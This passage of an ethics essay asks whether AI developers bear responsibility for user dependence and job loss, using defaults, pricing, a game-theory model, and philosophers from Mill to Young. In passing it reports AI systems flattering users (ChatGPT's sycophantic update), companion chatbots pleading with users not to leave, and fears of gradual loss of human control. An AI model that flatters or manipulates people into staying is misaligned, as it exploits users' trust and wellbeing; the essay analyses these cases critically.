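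The seller decides which of these choices are easiest. It chooses whether to charge per seat or per resolution, and whether replies go to an employee or straight to the customer by default. It also chooses what managers see. A dashboard that reports only the share of messages the agent resolved encourages managers to raise that share. If it also reported how many customers wrote again within a week, they would see some of the false resolutions.

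A seller could make training a default. If the furniture shop's agent sent a tenth of the easy messages to new employees, they would get 60 a day, a little more than one person's work. The shop would pay roughly one extra salary and save about $1,200 a month in fees. The shop could turn the setting off, but a manager would then have to decide to stop training people, instead of finding out years later that nobody had learned the job.

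## Whether developers are responsible for dependence and displacement

If the furniture shop stops training beginners, its manager made that decision, but the seller of its AI agent chose a price and a default setting that made the decision easy. Asking whether the seller is responsible can mean asking whether its choices helped cause the result, whether it deserves blame, or whether it now has a duty to do something about it.

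Whether someone caused a harm, deserves blame for it or has a duty to remedy it are separate questions, and their answers can differ. Claude usually favours the same methods of analysis, so it could push thousands of analysts towards one answer. Until researchers measured that influence, Anthropic could have been a cause of the uniformity without deserving much blame. Now it can't claim ignorance, and it has a duty to look for a remedy because it controls Claude's default behaviour. A public job centre has a duty to help the letting agency's former assistant, although it did nothing to cause the loss of her old job. A company that instructed its AI companion to plead with lonely users would deserve blame for trying, even if every user ignored the pleas.

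### Four tests

A developer controls a choice if it could have decided differently and users can't easily reverse the decision. An effect is foreseeable if the developer knew of it or would have found it with reasonable testing. An alternative is workable if it reduces the harm without burdening the developer too much or spoiling what people value in the product. Finally, the developer's choice must still have contributed to the harm once we account for other people's decisions. If an employer would have cut the same jobs with any product on the market, the design of the one it used made no difference to those job losses.

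A developer is a cause of an outcome if it had control and its contribution remains after other causes are considered. It can be blamed only if it also could have foreseen the outcome and had a workable alternative, because it is unfair to blame a company for something it could not foresee or avoid. A developer with control and a workable alternative may have a duty to act even if it did nothing wrong before. These tests resemble the ones American courts apply to defective products, but they also cover harm that falls short of an injury, such as a lost skill.

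| Case | Control | Foreseeable effect | Workable alternative | Survives others' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's automatic approval | Strong, though users can switch back | Less manual checking, yes; lost skill, unmeasured | Prompts protect poorly; plan reviews may do better | Partly: many users had already avoided the prompts |
| Dots and Muse | Strong over what the agent may do | Too early to tell | Yes: suggestions only | Partly: users choose which apps to connect |
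| Agents that advise analysts | Strong | Yes, since the 2026 experiment | Probably: argue for both options | Mostly: analysts seldom overruled the agent |
| Claude's scripts for personal messages | Strong over replies, weak over requests | Yes, since January 2026 | Yes: ask what the user wants to say | Partly: users request the scripts and send them |
| ChatGPT's flattering update | Strong | Yes: staff had discussed the risk | Yes: a test before release | Yes, until complaints forced a reversal |
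| Companion apps' replies to goodbyes | Strong, but weaker for characters that users wrote | Longer chats, yes; dependence, unproven | Yes: a plain goodbye | Yes for longer chats |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat for teenagers | Strong | Alleged, but no jury decided | Yes: the age limit it later adopted | Disputed |
| Business agents that finish the work | Shared with employers | Yes overall, but hard to predict for one firm | Yes for training beginners; unclear for keeping jobs | Weakly: employers can buy a rival's agent |

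Companion design comes closest to meeting all four. When a companion pleads with people to stay, they gain little from it, and Flourish managed without such replies. But nobody has proved that a few extra minutes a night lead to dependence, so there is a stronger case for blaming a developer for the pressure itself than for any dependence that follows.

If agents asked for approval before every command by default, users would be less safe and might not keep their skills. It is hard to blame Anthropic for a loss of skill that nobody has measured and that no known default would prevent. But Anthropic has the users and records needed to measure this loss, so it has a duty to do so.

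Business automation differs from the other cases in who is harmed. The companion user picked the app, and the programmer can change the mode, but a young applicant whom the shop never hires had no say. The developer also has the least control in this case, because the shop decides how many people it needs and could buy another developer's agent. The applicant may therefore have a good claim to somebody's help but a weak claim that one particular developer caused her loss. A lost job is also not always a wrong, since an employer that needs fewer people has not necessarily cheated anyone. For displacement, then, the duty to help people through the change matters more than blame.

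### Those who set defaults and those who accept them

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, in *Nudge* (2008), call anyone who organises the setting in which others decide a "choice architect". A canteen manager has to put some dish at eye level, so she cannot avoid influencing what people eat. Thaler and Sunstein think she should do it with the diners' welfare in mind. OpenAI is in a similar position when it picks ChatGPT's default model. It knows that most people will keep the default, so it cannot treat the result as millions of independent decisions.

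This is a good argument for holding developers responsible for how people use a default. It is a weaker argument for holding them responsible for dependence, because a developer who can predict that people will leave a setting alone may not know how that will affect people's abilities after five years.

The economist Milton Friedman took nearly the opposite view in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970). He argued that a manager who spends a company's money on social goals is imposing a tax on its owners and customers that nobody voted for. He thought that managers should pursue profit within the law and ethical custom, and leave public purposes to governments. On this view, the furniture shop decides whom to employ, and the seller of the agent owes the shop's former staff nothing beyond what the law requires.

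But Friedman ruled out deception, so his view does not excuse a developer whose AI companion insists it is a real person. His argument also depends on customers knowing what they are buying. The letting agency's owner can judge whether a chatbot's letters are good, but when she subscribes she cannot tell whether she will still be able to write her own in five years.

Anthropic divides responsibility by contract with businesses that build on Claude. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that these businesses take on responsibility for Claude's appropriate use within their products, and that Anthropic is "ultimately responsible for Claude". A business and Anthropic can both be responsible for the same harm. If a shop orders its Claude-based agent to mislead customers about refunds, the shop is to blame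 for the order, and Anthropic is to blame for any failure to train Claude to refuse it.

### Responsibility among many people

The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this kind of difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it can seem that none of them is responsible. Thompson preferred to ask of each person whether their action or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected both holding whoever is in charge responsible for everything and holding the whole organisation collectively responsible.

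That approach gives a more precise account of who was responsible for ChatGPT's flattering update. The employees who warned that the model was too sycophantic contributed to the release only if they could have done more to stop it. Managers who knew of the warning and chose to release it anyway have less of an excuse. Whoever decided to measure approval without testing for flattery contributed earlier, perhaps without realising it. Blaming "OpenAI" treats these people alike, which may be fair when deciding who should pay compensation but does not identify who should have acted differently.

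Blaming one party also does not reduce the blame another deserves. An employer may deserve full blame for lying to staff about why it dismissed them, and a seller that knowingly exaggerated what its AI agent could do is no less to blame for doing so.

Thompson's questions are less useful when everyone has behaved acceptably. Suppose 1,000 companies each decide not to replace one junior employee who resigns. Each has a sensible reason and none breaks a promise, but the next year's graduates find 1,000 fewer jobs. The philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about such cases in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006) and the posthumous *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her best-known example is Sandy, a single mother who cannot find a flat she can afford near her work. Her landlord, the letting agents and her employer all act within ordinary rules, yet she faces homelessness.

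Young argued that everyone who takes part in the processes behind such an injustice shares a responsibility to change them, even if they are not guilty of anything. This responsibility is forward-looking, and people can meet it only by acting together. How much a person or organisation should do depends on their power over those processes, how much they gain from them, their interest in changing them and their ability to organise with others.

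By those measures, a leading AI developer should do a lot about the lost junior jobs. It earns money from the change, it can alter the products, and it has data that graduates and small employers lack. It could publish data on how its customers' hiring changes, make training beginners a default, or help pay for a scheme that several companies run together. The furniture shop has a smaller duty, perhaps to take on a trainee when it can afford one.

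In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum objected that this lets people off too lightly. She thought that someone who has a duty to help and does nothing for years eventually deserves blame. Her point applies well to developers. A company might reasonably not have known in 2023 what its agents would do to junior hiring, but it has a poorer excuse if it learns of the effect from its own interviews in 2026 and has still done nothing by 2030.

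Some remedies, though, are beyond any one company. Suppose the company that sells the furniture shop its agent offers to retrain the ten people the shop no longer needs, at $5,000 each. That costs $50,000, more than four months of the shop's fees, and a rival that offers no retraining can undercut it. A government could instead put a 5% tax on all such agents, which would raise $600 a month from this shop, and no seller could undercut the others by refusing to contribute. Governments can also insure workers against a loss of income and require every company to report the same figures.

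This supports Friedman's view that public purposes need public money, but developers still bear some responsibility. A developer that tells displaced workers to look to the government, while lobbying against the tax that would pay for their support, is helping to block that support.

### Whether a rival would sell it anyway

Developers often defend a doubtful product by saying that a competitor would supply it if they did not. An example with invented numbers helps show when this is a good excuse. Two developers, A and B, share a market of one million users of companion apps. Each can build a plain app, which simply says goodbye when a user leaves, or a clinging one, which urges the user to stay. A plain app earns $20 per user a year and makes 2% of its users dependent. A clinging app earns $16, because complaints and refunds cost money, and makes 10% dependent. If both developers choose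 the same design, they split the market equally, but if only one builds a clinging app, that developer gets 70% of the users.

| | B's app is plain | B's app clings |
|---|---|---|
| **A's app is plain** | A earns $10m, B earns $10m; 20,000 users dependent | A earns $6m, B earns $11.2m; 76,000 dependent |
| **A's app clings** | A earns $11.2m, B earns $6m; 76,000 dependent | A earns $8m, B earns $8m; 100,000 dependent |

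Developer A earns more by making its users dependent, whatever developer B does. The same is true for B, so both do it, and both earn less than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

A's managers can truthfully say that changing alone would cost A $2 million a year, but they would be wrong to say it would make no difference, because the number of dependent users would fall from 100,000 to 76,000. Changing alone would make no difference only if every user left A for B. For each tenth of the market that stays with A's plain app, 8,000 fewer people would be dependent.

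Even if everyone did leave, the excuse would have a limit. The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) imagined George, an unemployed chemist who can have a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a keener candidate will take the job. Williams thought this did not settle what George should do, because each of us has a special responsibility for what we ourselves do. A's managers could close the app, so by Williams's reasoning they have a special responsibility for their companion's pleas to users if they keep it open.

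Anthropic uses a version of the argument that George should take the job. It calls its business a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. That reasoning can justify entering a market only if the company then behaves better than the rival it keeps out, so it can't justify copying the rival's worst features.

In the example, the competition argument mostly shows that both developers need a common rule. A fine of more than $2 million a year for clinging would make the plain app more profitable whatever the other developer did. Both would then earn $10 million instead of $8 million, so a developer that sincerely dislikes the race should want the fine. If it campaigns against such a rule, it can no longer complain that competition left it no choice.

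OpenAI has asked for common rules on a different risk. In OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. They argued that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules, and wrote that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman also credited competition with giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. A rule against one harmful feature can preserve those benefits, since companies can still compete on everything else.

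Leading companies also have less reason than small ones to treat their rivals' behaviour as fixed. If A switches to a plain app first, it earns $10 million if B follows and $6 million if B does not, compared with $8 million when both apps cling. Going first therefore raises A's expected income if the chance that B follows is above one half. B might follow if users came to expect a plain goodbye or a regulator took A's design as the standard.

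Askell and colleagues write that commercial success gives Anthropic more influence over industry norms. If Anthropic uses that influence to justify its growth, it can hardly deny having it when someone questions its defaults. On 30 November, Anthropic acted first on another matter. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. It is too early to know whether others will do the same.

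The competition argument is stronger for displacement than for AI companions that cling to users. Employers who want to cut costs will readily leave a seller that refuses to automate jobs, so one seller's refusal may save hardly any of them. That can excuse a developer for selling an agent that replaces workers, but it doesn't excuse every setting the developer chooses. For example, a default that helps train beginners is unlikely to drive employers away if they can turn it off.

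### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise about reliance

Askell and colleagues judge reliance by a stricter standard than user satisfaction. Claude should not flatter people or foster excessive engagement or reliance, and reliance is acceptable only if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can just supply it, but if they have said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. When people come for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares whether they have other support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship does them good.

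The standard is sensible but hard to apply. The owner of the letting agency would probably endorse getting help with tonight's letter. She might not endorse losing the ability to write one herself within five years, but she won't consider that unless somebody raises it. Claude usually sees only one conversation, and asking her every time whether she would like to practise would be tiresome. Anthropic could ask her once, after several months of similar letters.

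OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its rules for how models should behave, describes the assistant as fundamentally a tool for empowering users and developers, and aims to give them as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a few hard rules bind everyone, while users can change the defaults. For example, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without first demanding an ethical justification, because OpenAI does not want to make such broad moral judgments for its users.

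The *Model Spec* also commits OpenAI to optimising responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". But OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, and a company in that position could count every returning user as satisfied and sincerely believe it had kept the promise. As OpenAI acknowledges, the rules also cover the model and not the whole product, so they explain little about why ChatGPT sends a notification or which version wins an A/B test.

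*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from inside OpenAI, describes the company's choice of a default personality that is warm but does not seek emotional bonds with users. It explains that giving the assistant a fictional past or a fear of death would invite "unhealthy dependence".

Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as intended. OpenAI has released tests that anyone can use to check its models against its rules, and Anthropic says it reports lapses when it releases models. The documents still affect the question of blame, because a company that has written that products optimised for engagement can fail people in the long run cannot later claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

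The promises about reliance offer little protection against displacement because they protect the person using the model, and the young applicant does not use the furniture shop's agent. The shop is Anthropic's customer, and Askell and colleagues tell Claude to respect a business's right to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued in public about how much people should eventually leave to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Mills also cited public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who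 had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions over to AI. Supporters usually compare this to driving, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman wanted people to "have the agency over the future". Neither named Anthropic, but an Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

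Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro's (2026) Newsweek report, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, even if handing over authority would be more efficient. He accepted that companies might have to slow or stop a deployment that threatened severe job disruption.

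Amodei also accused rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning, saying that they talked about human control without changing what they built. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks. Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it was reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

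The products partly support Amodei's criticism. OpenAI calls for human control and also turns Dots on by default for its largest business customers, while Meta offers most of Muse free. OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in their documents than in their agents. OpenAI calls its assistant a tool, whereas Askell and colleagues hope that Claude might help solve humanity's problems as an active participant rather than a tool. Both OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents that work while the customer is away.

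Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful for judging one product, but it does not address gradual disempowerment, a scenario in which people lose control through the tasks they delegate, without voting to let AI govern. A ministry could use AI to draft its rules, estimate their costs and answer the public's objections, and still have a minister sign every page. To tell whether the minister governs, one would have to know how often she could explain a rule or send it back.

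Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that there is a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. He said people share this expectation because they feel it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)). A note to the published lecture states that the views are his own (Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026)). If he is right that the expectation is widely shared, it could help to fulfill itself. Developers who think an outcome is certain have little reason to spend money on preventing it, and each can point to the others' acceptance of it as proof.

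### Whether protecting users is paternalistic

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes the loss of human autonomy as a systemic risk, along with effects on jobs. Such risks come from the widespread use of AI and need not involve a malfunction or a malicious user. The report uses autonomy to mean people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. It cites early evidence that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and that people often accept AI output without enough scrutiny. It does not recommend particular policies, so it leaves open how far a developer may go in protecting people from their own habits.

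Any such protection can be criticized as paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considers a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time for anyone to warn him. Mill argues that someone may pull him back, because he presumably does not want to fall into the river. If he only risks falling and understands that risk, others should warn him and then let him cross. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people too agitated or absorbed to think clearly.

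The same test applies to friction, meaning anything in a product that slows people down. Friction protects users' judgment if it gives them something they lack, such as a fact or a moment to think, and then leaves the decision to them. An AI agent does this when it tells an analyst that her conclusion depends on how she measures productivity. So does the break reminder that OpenAI shows in long ChatGPT sessions, provided users can dismiss it. Friction overrides judgment if it continues after an informed adult has decided. For example, a chatbot would override the letting agent's judgment if it refused to write her letters until she had tried herself, unless she had asked it to teach her.

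By this standard, OpenAI had a fair reason to make the less validating GPT-5 the default, since users could have switched back if GPT-4o had remained available. It overrode their judgment more seriously by removing GPT-4o the same day. A company may still retire a model because it is expensive or unsafe, but it should give that reason instead of telling adults that their attachment was a mistake.

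Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) take this objection further in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, arguing that companies and regulators assume anyone who has a close relationship with a chatbot is confused, without having shown that they know better. Many neurodivergent or isolated users understand what AI is, and some of them would have no one to talk to without a chatbot. If such a user objects, others may treat her objection as another symptom of confusion. Bye and Kuhlmann distinguish rules about what a product does from attempts to correct how a person understands her own experience.

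They also accept that products which simulate emotion for commercial purposes can exploit people, so their objection does not count against banning chatbots from pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye. Such a ban restricts the company and leaves the user free to chat for as long as she likes. The objection does count against constant reminders that her companion has no feelings, which she probably knows already, and against chat-time limits that adults cannot switch off.

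In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) seek a middle ground between leaving all users alone and restricting them all. Five of the six researchers work at Chinese universities and one at the technology company Ant Group. They argue that if a developer removes warmth from every conversation, lonely users lose real support and may move to apps with fewer safeguards. If it restricts only listed groups, such as older people or those with a diagnosis, it labels people as vulnerable who may be doing well and misses someone who lost her job last week. They propose that a chatbot add safeguards when a user's situation calls for them, for instance when she begins to treat it as her only confidant, and ease them when the situation changes. They keep age as a reason for extra protection because some risks to children do not show up in what the children write.

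This fits Mill's exceptions better than a fixed list does, but the chatbot would have to follow a person's mood and relationships over weeks, which requires the memory and close attention that also make companion chatbots hard to leave. It would also make mistakes. For example, it might keep suggesting that a grieving man call a friend when he wants to talk about his wife. A developer could reduce both problems by asking the user in advance, on a calm day, what he would like the chatbot to do if he starts talking to it every night. He would then be following his own decision rather than the company's.

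Paternalism is a much weaker objection at work, because the people who need protection are often not the ones making the choice. A default that sends some easy messages to the furniture shop's trainees protects them, since they have no control over the setting, but the manager can still turn it off.
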